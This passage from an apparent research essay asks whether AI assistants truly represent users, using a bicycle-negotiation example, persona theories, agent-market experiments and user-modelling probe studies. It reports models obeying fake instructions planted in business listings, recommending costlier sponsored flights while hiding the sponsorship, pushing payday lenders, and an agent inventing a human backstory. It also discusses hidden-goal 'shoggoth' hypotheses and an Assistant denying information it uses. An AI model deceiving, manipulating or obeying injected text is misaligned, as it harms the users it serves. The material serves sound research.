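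Birch could answer that the stored keys and values add nothing to the transcript and the weights, since a server can rebuild them from those two alone. Even so, Beckmann and Butlin's reply shows that more than written text connects the passes, because the plan for the word "rabbit" began to have effects before the word appeared in the text. The reply does less to show that there is a lasting party, since the plan lasted for one line of verse and a commitment to Ana would have to last through a negotiation.

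### Three ways to draw the boundaries

Beckmann and Butlin identify three serious candidates and do not choose between them. On the *virtual-instance view*, one mind belongs to a whole conversation that a single model handles. On the *instance-persona view*, a mind is the part of a virtual instance during which one persona is active. On the *model-persona view*, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that generate behaviour when a particular persona is active, so a single Assistant is present on every server that runs the model.

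Beckmann and Butlin take personas seriously because of research on activations. Lu and colleagues prompted three models to play 275 roles and recorded their activations. In one model, 4 directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation between roles, while it took 8 and 19 in the other two. The direction that accounted for the most variation ran from roles close to the Assistant, like teacher and librarian, to roles like ghost and demon. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the Assistant and the "evil" persona that emergent misalignment brings out occupy stable regions that a model tends to enter and stay in.

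Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that the evidence for such regions is partial. The model-persona view depends most on this evidence, because without boundaries between personas it would be unclear whether two conversations involved the same persona. A role is usually shallower than a persona. They cite a study in which the Assistant still refused harmful requests while playing Voldemort, but a more deeply induced Voldemort did not refuse them. If Ana asks for a ruthless negotiator, she probably gets the Assistant in a role.

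The three views differ on what happens when a persona changes mid-conversation. Defenders of the virtual-instance view can point to Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his brain, but who is generally regarded as the same person before and after. On the instance-persona view, a new mind begins when the persona changes, but it can access what its predecessor learned about Ana through the stored keys and values. Beckmann and Butlin consider this a real drawback, since the new individual would begin already connected to another's mental life.

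On the model-persona view, if Ben bargains through an assistant that runs on the same model as Ana's, the same mind would be working for both sides, with no memory shared between the two conversations. Beckmann and Butlin find it strange that parts of one mind could oppose each other, but they don't regard this as a decisive objection. A human agent who secretly acted for both buyer and seller would have a conflict of interest. Most of the usual harm would be absent here because neither conversation would have access to the other's secrets, but it would be hard to say that Ana had a representative of her own.

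### Information in the network belongs to every view

All the views lead us to expect Ana's minimum to be somewhere in the activations, because the network computes every character it produces, and so whatever the Assistant knows must be somewhere in the network. Finding it there therefore wouldn't show that the network is keeping track of Ana and that the Assistant is only a mask. A fictional murderer's motive must likewise be somewhere in the novelist's brain, but that doesn't give the novelist a motive for murder.

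A more useful question is whose perspective the information belongs to. In the story about Linda and David, the network has to keep David's secret ambition separate from what Linda knows, or her next line won't make sense. In Ana's conversation, the Assistant knows the minimum and Ben does not. The information is tied to the Assistant's perspective if the network keeps track of that difference, but not if every character's lines draw on the minimum equally. Beckmann and Butlin cite some evidence that perspective matters inside networks, including a direction that tracked the preferences of whichever persona was current.

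To test whose behaviour the information guides, researchers could also alter the activations so that the minimum becomes 150. If only the Assistant's offers fall, the information guides the Assistant. If Ben's lines and the platform's sales log also shift towards the same result, something wider than the Assistant is using the information.

### Four tests

None of these authors works out in detail the implications of their view for a user model, but they follow fairly directly. In the tests below, Ana has told the Assistant her minimum, and Ben has joined the conversation.

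Researchers could first steer the network from the Assistant to a selfish dealer without changing the transcript. If only characters have goals, the facts about Ana should remain available, but the dealer should use them for himself. If the network has its own goals, the Assistant and the dealer should pursue the same goal in different styles. If a router chooses the character, facts about the users should also affect which character appears once the steering stops. The facts could remain available under all three of Beckmann and Butlin's views, which differ on whether the dealer is the party that accepted Ana's task.

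Researchers could also read the activations while Ben is typing. On the operating-system view, the network should mainly be modelling Ben, as it would any speaker, and the Assistant's assessment of his offer may appear only when its own turn begins. A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin gives some support to this view. A network with its own goals should register anything relevant to them, whoever is speaking, and a router would need its signals before the next reply starts. Finding that the activations already represent Ben's eagerness to buy as good for Ana would be more informative than finding only that they represent him as eager, which would fit every view.

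In another test, the network generates Ben's next message instead of the Assistant's. If only characters have goals, Ben should bargain for himself, unaware of the minimum. If the network has goals, Ben's lines should serve those goals too. On the author view, he may give in because the story is leading to that outcome. A router would probably have little effect in a situation so unlike its training. Defenders of the operating-system view can also appeal to *persona leakage*, in which the Assistant's traits affect other text. Marks and colleagues offer this as one explanation of why Claude favoured the outcome it preferred when it generated a user's report of a coin flip.

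Suppose Ben asks whether the Assistant knows the seller's minimum. It says no, yet it refuses an offer of 199 and accepts 200. On the operating-system view, the Assistant is lying or the network is portraying it badly. On the shoggoth view, the Assistant could be sincere while the network uses the number, and a router could pass the question to a character who doesn't know the answer. On its own, the denial does little to show that the Assistant and the network are separate agents, because people also misreport what influences them. An estate agent may sincerely deny that a buyer's accent affected how she treated him, even when it did.

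| View | The persona changes | Ben is typing | The network generates Ben's message | The Assistant denies what the network uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system, or faithful actor | Facts about Ana stay; the new character uses them for its own ends | Mainly a model of Ben; the Assistant's assessment may wait for its turn | Ben bargains for himself, unaware of the minimum | The Assistant is lying, or the network portrays it badly |
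| Masked shoggoth, or unfaithful actor | Facts stay and serve the same hidden goal | Information relevant to the hidden goal is active | Ben's lines also favour the hidden goal | The Assistant may be sincere while the information serves the hidden goal |
| Router | Same as operating system, except that facts about users also affect which character comes next | Signals for choosing the next character are active | Same as operating system | A character without the information may be answering, so nobody lies |
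| Author | Facts stay and serve the expected plot | Expectations about the plot are active | Ben's lines follow the plot; hard to tell from shoggoth | The Assistant may be sincere because the plot requires its ignorance |
| Virtual instance, or thread | Same observations as operating system; the same party holds the facts | Information carries on through Ben's turn | The information is available; no prediction about whom Ben's lines favour | One party uses and denies it, through a lie or poor self-knowledge |
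| Instance-persona | Same observations as operating system; a new party holds the facts | Same as operating system | Same as operating system | Same as virtual instance, unless the persona has changed in between |
| Model-persona | Same as instance-persona; restoring the Assistant brings back the earlier party | Same as operating system | Same as operating system | Same as instance-persona |
| No lasting party (Birch) | Same observations as operating system; each pass recovers the facts from the text | No prediction of its own | No prediction of its own | No lasting party both uses and denies it |

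The last four views in the table concern who owns the information, and all are compatible with the operating-system account of where goals come from. So an experiment could confirm that account's predictions and still leave open whether Ana dealt with one party, several in succession, or none. To decide that, we need an argument about what it takes to keep holding a role.

Experiments are more useful for testing whether the network has goals of its own, although persona leakage complicates them. If the network generates a message in which Ben accepts a high price, the Assistant's traits may have leaked into Ben, or the network may be pursuing a goal. The rest of the message could help distinguish these explanations. Leakage should make Ben more polite and helpful in general, whereas a network pursuing the high price could leave him as rude as before and change only his offer.

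## Behaviour when someone's interests are at stake

An assistant should bargain differently depending on whom it acts for, and researchers can observe any difference without looking inside the network. In 2025 and 2026, several groups had language models buy, sell or advise for one party while someone else stood to gain from a different outcome.

### Buying and selling for users

Before trading began in Project Deal, Claude interviewed the participants about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what negotiating style. Anthropic used the answers to write instructions for each person's agent, and the agents then posted listings and haggled on Anthropic's Slack. Four copies of the market ran at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5,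 a smaller model. Participants exchanged real goods based on the results of only one of the all-Opus copies.

Many items sold more than once, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. On average, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling an item and paid $2.45 less when buying one. The median price was only $12, so these differences matter. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer each time.

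Opus moved prices in whichever direction helped the person it was working for, whereas a model that tended towards high prices would have raised them for buyers and sellers alike. This is good evidence that its behaviour depended on its assignment. However, an agent needs very little information to behave this way. An instruction to sell a bicycle for about $75 already specifies which side the agent is on, and the agent could follow it without keeping track of who gave it.

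The participants' wishes about style had a more limited effect. One participant, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent haggled for the bicycle in that voice. Participants who asked for aggressive bargaining were not significantly more likely to sell their items. Their items sold for about $6 more, but Anthropic found that this was almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews.

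People with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, against 4.05 for deals by Opus agents. In another failure, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a human chatting online and had forgotten it was acting as an AI agent. Ana's agent could harm her with a similar mistake, for example by inventing a history for the bicycle.

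Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which assistant agents order meals or hire contractors for customers, while service agents answer for the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Since the researchers had invented all of them, they could calculate exactly how well each customer did:

utility = value × fit − price

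Fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer needs and 0 if anything is missing. The value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. Someone who wants a meal that costs $20 on average therefore gains $20 by buying the right meal at that price, and loses $20 by paying the same for the wrong one. The researchers instructed each assistant agent to maximize its customer's utility.

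When the search tool gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest total customer utility the market allowed. But agents running on every model chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and hardly ever chose the third, so a business gained far more by answering quickly than by improving its price or its food. Total customer utility also fell when the search returned a hundred results instead of three, by 4 percent for GPT-4o and by 65 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

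The researchers also planted deceptive text in some of the businesses' descriptions, including false awards, scare stories about competitors and passages written to look like system instructions. This text had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it did sway GPT-4o and two small open models, which often sent all their payments to the dishonest business when they read the fake instructions.

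Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to the agents' mistakes, not to misaligned incentives. That is plausible, since nothing in the set-up rewarded an assistant agent for helping a business. But an agent can fail as a proxy through mistakes alone. It shows a failure of guidance if it always takes the first offer, because it barely uses the customer's wish for a low price, which is in its instructions. If it pays a restaurant because of an instruction in the menu, it has failed to distinguish its principal's instructions from other people's, which is a failure of grasp.

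Agents can also lose their role partway through a conversation. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents, mostly about transactions, and found that agents sometimes abandoned their assigned role and mirrored the other party. The rate reached 70 percent for some combinations of model and setting, and was still 32.8 percent for advanced reasoning models. The problem emerged in longer conversations, starting at about seven turns per agent. Requiring the agents to answer in a structured format reduced the rate to 9 percent. If Ana's agent started talking like a buyer in its eighth message, she would have good reason to doubt that whoever accepted her task was still carrying it out.

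### Customers against the company

In these markets, each agent had one party to serve. An assistant on a company's website often has two, because the company writes its instructions and the customer asks it for help. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tested what happens when the two want different things, using an assistant for booking flights. The company's instructions suggested that the assistant prioritize certain airlines, whose tickets earned the company a commission. When a user asked for a recommendation, the assistant had two flights to choose from, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

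The researchers tested 23 models, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user. Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

Other versions of the experiment gave the assistant subtler ways to favour the company. When users asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the sponsored alternative every time. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers in any model's answers. But when models mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed it in at least 95 percent of these cases, though it almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably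 than the user's choice.

In the most serious version, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the company had instructed the model to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the lenders in at most 1 percent of trials, while the other nine models tested did so in at least 60 percent.

The other models may still have been acting for someone, because operators can be principals too. An assistant that recommends the sponsored flight may be serving the company faithfully. A customer might think the assistant represents her when it represents the company. Wu and colleagues conclude that alignment methods which assume a single principal can fail when a model serves several parties.

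One follow-up experiment comes close to a test of principal-tracking. It kept the flights the same and changed only whether the assistant should serve the customer alone, the company alone, or both equally. Most models responded as one would hope, recommending the expensive flight least often when working for the customer and most often when working for the company, but many stopped well short of serving one party completely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini became more likely to recommend the expensive flight in all but one case, and often did so more than 90 percent of the time even when instructed to serve only the customer. Claude Opus 4.5 without extended thinking became much less likely to recommend it, whichever party it was supposed to serve. In these models, something other than the choice of principal seems to have had the larger effect.

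Another follow-up measured how far facts about the user affected the recommendation. The researchers told the assistant the user's wealth w and the commission rate r, and fitted this formula to its choices:

P(recommends sponsored flight) = σ( α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γ r c₁ )

Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ is the price of the other one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The number α measures the model's general readiness to recommend the sponsored flight, β its sensitivity to the user's loss, and γ its sensitivity to the company's commission. An extra $200 is a tenth of the wealth of someone with $2,000 but a thousandth of the wealth of someone with $200,000, so a model with a positive β is more reluctant to recommend the expensive flight to the poorer person. Most models were sensitive to the user's loss. Fewer responded consistently to the commission,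 although some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly have increased the rate.

When the user could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the expensive one in 21 percent of cases on average. When she could afford neither, the rate rose to 31 percent. Information about the user therefore affected the advice, but this doesn't show that the assistant was using it for her. Wu and colleagues point out that a user is unlikely to buy a ticket she can't afford, so an assistant working purely for the company would also have a reason to suggest the cheaper flight when she could afford only that one. The higher rate when she could afford neither fits this commercial explanation, since neither recommendation was likely to produce a sale, but it doesn't fit concern for the user very well.

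### Why conduct does not single out a candidate

In all these studies, an assistant's behaviour depends partly on whom it is instructed to serve. This can be explained whichever candidate is Ana's representative, because the instructions are part of the text the network processes.

A model might recommend the cheap flight when it is working for the customer and the expensive one when it is working for the company. This behaviour has several possible explanations. The Assistant may be a conscientious character who accepts whatever role it is given. If the network has goals of its own, it may pursue them by satisfying whoever writes the instructions. A router could be choosing a friendly adviser in one case and a salesman in the other. On the virtual-instance view, the two conversations involve two agents, each with its own client. If there is no representative at all, the model is a tool with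 different settings, like a spreadsheet whose formula has been changed from "lowest price" to "highest commission".

An agent's failures also have several possible explanations. If an agent tends to accept the first offer, and so sells Ana's bicycle for a low price, the habit could belong to the Assistant persona, or the network could be portraying that persona poorly or pursuing a goal of its own.

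More studies of this kind would help identify which models are safe to use, but they probably would not help determine whether the persona or the network acts for the user. They record the assistant's own turns, where the character's words and the network's output are the same text. Text that the network writes when the Assistant is not supposed to be speaking may be more informative.

### The coin flip

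Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user asks for one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, Claude is to work out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, a kind of task it likes according to Anthropic's earlier tests. If it lands tails, Claude is to write a program to help poison a city's water supply, which is among the tasks it likes least. The message breaks off just before the user reports the result, and the network has to supply the next word. It gave "heads" a probability of 88 percent and "tails" 1 percent, with the rest going to other continuations.

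The researchers paired each of five tasks that Claude likes with each of five that it dislikes, and used each pair twice with the sides of the coin swapped, which made 50 variants. The preferred task usually got a much higher probability, so a preference for the word "heads" does not explain the result. The pre-trained network that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was made from typically gave each outcome about 50 percent, so the effect must have come from later training.

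Marks and colleagues offer three explanations. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's and acts on them even when writing as someone else. On the narrative view, the network has learned to expect that events will generally go the way the Assistant would like, much as readers of certain novels expect things to go the hero's way. The third explanation is that the Assistant persona leaks into the user's message, so the only preferences involved are the Assistant's.

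The researchers seem right to think that the result counts against the extreme view that a post-trained network is purely a predictor of text, but doesn't decide between the three explanations. The example also has a weakness, because the disliked task is dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoids some very harmful content even in text with no user or Assistant. When the researchers gave it the beginning of a document on producing anthrax, it always changed the subject. A general tendency to steer text away from harm might therefore produce "heads" without any preference for dice problems. A choice between two harmless tasks, one interesting and one tedious, would better separate such a preference from harm avoidance.

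For Ana, the main limitation is that the experiment concerns the Assistant's own preferences, not a user's interests. Claude's dislike of helping poisoners comes from training and is present in every conversation, but the Assistant has to adopt Ana's goal of getting at least 200 euros for her bicycle from her instructions in a single conversation. A network could let the Assistant's permanent traits influence the lines it writes for other people without letting a newly adopted goal do the same.

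Researchers could easily adapt the experiment by having Ben write that he will pay 220 if his coin lands heads and 170 if it lands tails, and having the network complete his report of the result. They would run this once with the Assistant working for Ana and once with it working for Ben. If the reported result favoured whichever of them was the principal, then the principal's interests would be affecting text outside the Assistant's turn. All three explanations could still account for that, since the Assistant would now share its principal's preference. It would be more informative if the result did not depend on who the principal was, because that would suggest that the network acts for Ana only in the Assistant's own lines.

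### Writing the user's next message

In the coin-flip experiment, the model writes little more than a single word. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, had post-trained models write the user's whole next message. A model first answered a question as the Assistant. The researchers then added the marker that opens a user's turn and let the model continue. If its grasp of the user carries over, it should write what a person might say after reading that answer, such as a correction or a request for clarification. Another language model judged whether each message was a genuine reaction to the answer, and its judgments agreed fairly well with those of human judges.

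The researchers tested 11 models with downloadable weights, mainly on mathematics, science questions and tasks with detailed instructions. When the software always picked the most probable token, genuine reactions were rare. Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 42 percent in the smallest model to 97 percent in the largest, but no model in the family reacted genuinely more than 1 percent of the time on those problems. In one example, Qwen3.5-27B correctly worked out how many arm-wrestling matches a man had lost and then, writing as the user, repeated the original question word for word.

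The models failed in different ways. The Qwen3.5 models repeated the user's question in 79 percent of their messages. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models restated the Assistant's answer under the user's label 70 percent of the time. GLM-4.7 often kept planning an answer as though it were still the Assistant.

These results make it harder to interpret any experiment in which a network writes Ben's lines. If the generated Ben calls 220 euros a very fair price, the network may have a hidden goal of selling the bicycle, or it may still be writing as the Assistant. The second explanation fits the coin-flip result less well, because the user's message was already well under way when the network took over, and because Claude may not share the open models' habits.

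The models may be able to predict how a user would react despite the low rates. Sampling less probable tokens more often raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate from zero to 22 percent on the mathematics problems and to 36 percent on the hardest set of science questions. The rate also depends on the material, because someone who has just received the right answer to a sum has little left to say. A small Qwen model's rate was only 1 or 2 percent on the science questions and instruction tasks, but 37 percent on health conversations that a person had originally continued.

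Training the Assistant also changed how this small model wrote users' messages, although Shekkizhar and colleagues trained it only to collaborate better over several turns. One method raised its rate on the science questions and instruction tasks to between 46 and 48 percent, but its accuracy in mathematics fell from 63 to 40 percent. Reinforcement learning preserved the accuracy but raised the rate to only about 10 percent. So what a model learns as the Assistant can affect how well it portrays the user, which is unsurprising because the same weights produce both.

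The most suggestive example comes from GLM-4.7, which had written a poem about a eucalyptus tree. The researchers added a question at the end asking what the user thought. Writing as the user, the model praised the poem but complained that the request had been for at least 350 words. To write that, it had to keep track of what the user wanted and judge the Assistant's work by it, so the model can evidently retain some grasp of the user when it stops writing as the Assistant. But the user wanted only a longer poem, which the Assistant had no reason to refuse. Nobody had a minimum price to protect or a rival to outbid, so the experiment doesn't show whose interests a generated user would favour.

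## Reading the user from a network's activations

Output such as GLM-4.7's complaint about its own poem is only indirect evidence of the information a network holds about its user. Researchers can look for that information in the network more directly by training probes on its activations.

In the influential paper *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues set out to show people what a chatbot assumes about them. They trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an openly available model, to read four user traits: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Their training data was between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per trait, in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played users with a given trait.

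Chen and colleagues' *reading probes* used the activations after an added prompt that asked the model about the user, and were right 94 to 98 percent of the time. Their *control probes* used the activations at the end of the user's own message, and were right 91 to 96 percent of the time. To steer the chatbot, they pushed the activations along a control probe's direction, and it answered as though talking to a different sort of user.

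Viégas (2024), one of the researchers, soon questioned in a talk what such probes detect. Her example was a user who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" and whom the socioeconomic probe classifies as wealthy. The probe may have detected that the user is wealthy, or only that the message mentions an expensive car. Similarly, if Ana mentions her grandchildren while describing her bicycle, a probe could classify her as an older person just because older people use the word "grandchildren".

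### How much the wording gives away

Everything a network can learn about Ana in a conversation comes from the text. The useful question is therefore whether its activations contain more than a much simpler method could extract from the same words. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to answer it by placing each probe's score between two reference points. The *floor* is the score that a simple method reaches from a limited description of the input, such as word counts. The *ceiling* is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and a probe recovers this share of it:

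U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe identifies users' gender correctly 94 percent of the time, and perfect accuracy is possible. If predictions from word counts are right only half the time, the probe achieves (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88 of the possible improvement over them. If word counts already reach 92 percent, the probe achieves only (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25.

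The less impressive figures for Chen and colleagues' gender probe are the correct ones. Garg trained a classifier on the words, pairs of adjacent words and short strings of letters in their conversations, without using a language model. It did about as well as the probes on every trait. The values of U below were calculated from unrounded scores, so they differ slightly from values calculated from the rounded ones.

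| Trait | Always guessing the commonest answer | Wording alone | Reading probe | U | Control probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.96 | −0.78 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 | 0.93 | −1.17 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.95 | −0.43 |

A negative value means the probe did worse than the classifier. Even a small shortfall produces a large negative value, because the headroom is only 2 to 8 percentage points. Garg therefore prefers to compare the raw scores. Each reading probe scores within the margin of error of the wording score, and each control probe scores below the wording score.

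The classifier did just as well when it was given only the user's turns, so the clues were in what the imaginary users wrote. But when Garg trained it on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations generated by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 percent, because it had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes when imitating a particular kind of user, such as a teenager.

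Garg concludes that the probes' scores don't establish whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model. The two models wrote these conversations to display a trait, so the text alone was almost enough to identify it, and a network with an excellent user model would have scored about the same.

In Garg's reanalysis of research on truth, probes trained on statements that compare two numbers could also tell correct from incorrect Spanish translations, with 97 percent accuracy. A classifier trained on the wording of the same number statements did no better than chance on the translations, since nothing in that wording helps with Spanish. A similar test might provide better evidence for age, by training a probe on users who mention grandchildren or homework and testing it on users who reveal their age in quite different ways.

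### Whether the steering results survive

Garg's method does not test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, so the criticism does not undermine the steering results. All the control probes scored below the wording, yet Chen and colleagues steered with these probes. In a follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues measured how a user's attributes affect the internal representation in several openly available chatbots, then examined the effects of changing that representation. They concluded that the user model had a causal role in every chatbot they tested.

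It is less certain what the directions represent. A direction that separates wealthy from poor users might represent the user's wealth or just expensive things in general. In either case, pushing the activations towards the wealthy end would probably make the chatbot recommend a better hotel. To test which it is, researchers could push the activations the same way while a user asks which bicycle a penniless student should buy. If the direction represents the user's own wealth, the advice should hardly change, but if it represents expensive things in general, the chatbot should recommend a more expensive bicycle.

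### Using the network's own answers as labels

Probes like Chen and colleagues' learn from labels that researchers supply. If Ana is 35 but the network represents her as 60, a probe that outputs 35 has missed the network's estimate of her age. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's own answers as labels instead.

Researchers let a network read a conversation and then ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user's income is low, middle or high. They rotate the order of the options and average the probabilities, because models tend to favour certain letters. The average counts as the network's belief about the user, whether or not it is true.

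Next they take two copies of the network, a "teacher" that reads only the conversation and a "student" that gets only the question. A matrix A compresses the teacher's activations h at the end of the conversation into a list v of 128 numbers, and a matrix B adds this list to the student's activations s:

v = A h, and s becomes s + B v.

Training adjusts A and B until the student's answers match the recorded beliefs. Both copies of the network stay fixed. Since the student never sees the conversation, anything it gets right about this particular user must have come through those 128 numbers.

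Holmov and colleagues trained the method on about 50,000 texts from real conversations and a safety dataset, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The short list was 32 times smaller than the original activations but kept nearly all the information about the user that a linear probe could find in them. The researchers then steered the short list, for example from "male" to "female", and counted how often the model's answers about the user changed to match. On Llama-3.1-8B, the answers did so 78 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for ordinary steering on the full activations and 13 percent for a random push of the same size. The advantage over ordinary steering was 23 percentage points on OLMo-3-7B and 13 on Qwen3-8B, where even random pushes changed 27 percent of the answers.

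The same researchers tested whether artificial clues are a good substitute for natural ones. They put statements that revealed a trait before ordinary requests and trained probes on the results. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar examples but only 0.39 to 0.43 on what the models inferred from natural conversations. Probes trained on natural inferences scored 0.66 to 0.72 on those same inferences. This also supports Garg's worry, since a probe can be nearly perfect on users invented to display a trait and still miss most of what a network infers about real ones.

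However, Holmov and colleagues compared their probes with random numbers, not with a classifier trained only on the wording, so we can't tell how much the probes improve on the wording alone. The steering results are better evidence but also have weaknesses. Changing one trait also changed 37 percent of the answers about the other twelve. Training selected A and B for their effect on the student's answers, so the experiment shows that such a list of numbers can control a network's answers about a user, but it is weaker evidence that the network normally relies on the same numbers. In one demonstration, writing a different user into the network also changed the protagonist of a story. The model may have been tailoring the story to its reader, or the numbers may represent "female" in general rather than the user's gender.

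### Beliefs revealed in replies

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, take a more behavioural approach. For example, a user might mention the Eiffel Tower and later ask for the exchange rate with the dollar. If the model gives the rate for the euro, it has treated the user as French, and the researchers call this assumption a *revealed belief*. They require a reading of the user model to match such beliefs. Altering the activations to change the reading must also change the model's behaviour.

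Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce produced the readings by training a *decoder*, a copy of the network that takes another copy's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" They trained it on up to 109,000 examples covering 74 attributes. In a typical example, a system prompt describes someone who exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat. The decoder received only the activations from the user's question, so any information about exercise had to reach those activations through attention. The researchers kept only examples in which the model's reply fitted the description.

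They also tested the decoder on real conversations with users who had filled in a survey about themselves. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder's answer matched the user's actual gender 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when they simply asked the model. It matched the model's revealed belief 73 percent of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' real genders did. So the decoder seems to pick up the model's belief about the user, even when that belief is wrong.

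Revealed beliefs were hard to measure in real conversations because the follow-up question could influence the answer. For example, when the researchers asked the model to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. They found two questions that worked for gender on the smaller model, but none that worked for other attributes or for the 70-billion-parameter version.

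A decoder that read one middle layer was often as accurate as one that read every layer, but it was much worse for steering. The researchers could change the activations until the single-layer decoder reported a new trait, but the model kept treating the user as before. The decoder had evidently found information in a form that did not control the model's replies. As a further check, the researchers identified small groups of neurons that influence the model's guess about a user's country, such as 14 neurons for France, and increased their activations. Both decoders' reports changed to match the model's new behaviour, although neither had been trained on such interventions.

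That check matters because the decoder is a capable language model. If the activations contain little more than the word "kimchi", the decoder could infer that the user is probably Korean. Since it starts with the same weights as the model it examines, it might also make the same mistakes. Adjusting neurons without changing the text makes it less likely that the decoder is only making its own inferences, at least for nationality. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that passing their two tests does not guarantee that they have found the model's "true" representation of the user, and they doubt that one always exists.

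Newer methods don't require researchers to choose a trait in advance. In work published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. For three Claude models, the descriptions included traits of the user such as gender or occupation. They could in principle also mention whom the model is working for.

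### Traits, aims and the person being served

A probe could look for Ana's traits, such as her age. It could look for her beliefs and aims, such as her belief that the bicycle is worth 250 euros and her wish to get at least 200. Or it could look for her standing as the person the assistant serves. Only a probe for her standing would detect principal-tracking.

Chen and colleagues' probes and most of Transluce's cover traits. Holmov and colleagues go somewhat further. Their thirteen attributes include whether the user has good intentions and whether the user wants the truth, confirmation or help in persuading someone, though none is as specific as a minimum price. Four of the attributes shared nearly the same direction, which ran from users who are hostile, sceptical, ill-intentioned and intolerant of errors to users who are the opposite. A probe for a user's intentions may therefore be measuring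 a general impression of how friendly the user is.

Research on specific beliefs has mostly used stories about other people, such as a character named Sally who thinks the ball is in the basket. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) instead studies conversations in which the user holds the belief. This is closer to Ana's case, but the paper doesn't examine whom the assistant is serving.

Hardly any research has examined whether a network's activations represent the user as the one being served. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that researchers largely omit the principal, as distinct from the agent's conversation partner, when they describe, train and measure AI agents. Existing probes of roles and authority are closely related, but they don't show whether a network represents the user as the principal.

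Some probes detect the speaker's role. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes on identical passages under different turn labels and found that the probes responded more to a passage's style than to its label. Even a perfect probe of this kind would identify Ben and Ana only as users, so it could not tell them apart.

Other studies predict whose instruction a model will follow. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models incompatible instructions, such as a system prompt requiring a structured data format and a user request for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt only 10 percent of the time. A probe applied just before the reply began predicted with 97 percent accuracy which instruction would be followed.

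Balp-Straffon and colleagues also measured a floor, using a classifier that knew only which instructions were in conflict, how each side had phrased them and which side had given which. It reached 80 percent. If the ceiling is 1, the probe closes (0.97 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.85 of the gap between floor and ceiling, far more than any of the user-trait probes that Garg reanalysed. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to chance. They raised compliance with the system prompt from 13 to 53 percent on a set of four conflicts by steering along the average of four probes' directions. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 16 percent, so high accuracy was again a poor guide to what affects behaviour.

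This is good evidence that the network represents which instruction it is about to follow. But as the researchers point out, a model that sometimes follows one side and sometimes the other must represent the difference somehow. A model can also follow someone's instruction about format without working for them, just as an estate agent who speaks more slowly at the buyer's request is still selling for the owner.

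A network may not represent "authority" as a single thing. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) compared conflicts between the system prompt and the user with conflicts that involve social authority, and found that the probes for the two kinds of conflict pointed in clearly different directions. *PRISM* (2026) recovers lists of instructions from the activations during a reply, and measures how many of the real instructions each list includes and how many false ones it adds. A list containing "don't sell below 200 euros" could therefore get a perfect score without showing that the instruction came from Ana.

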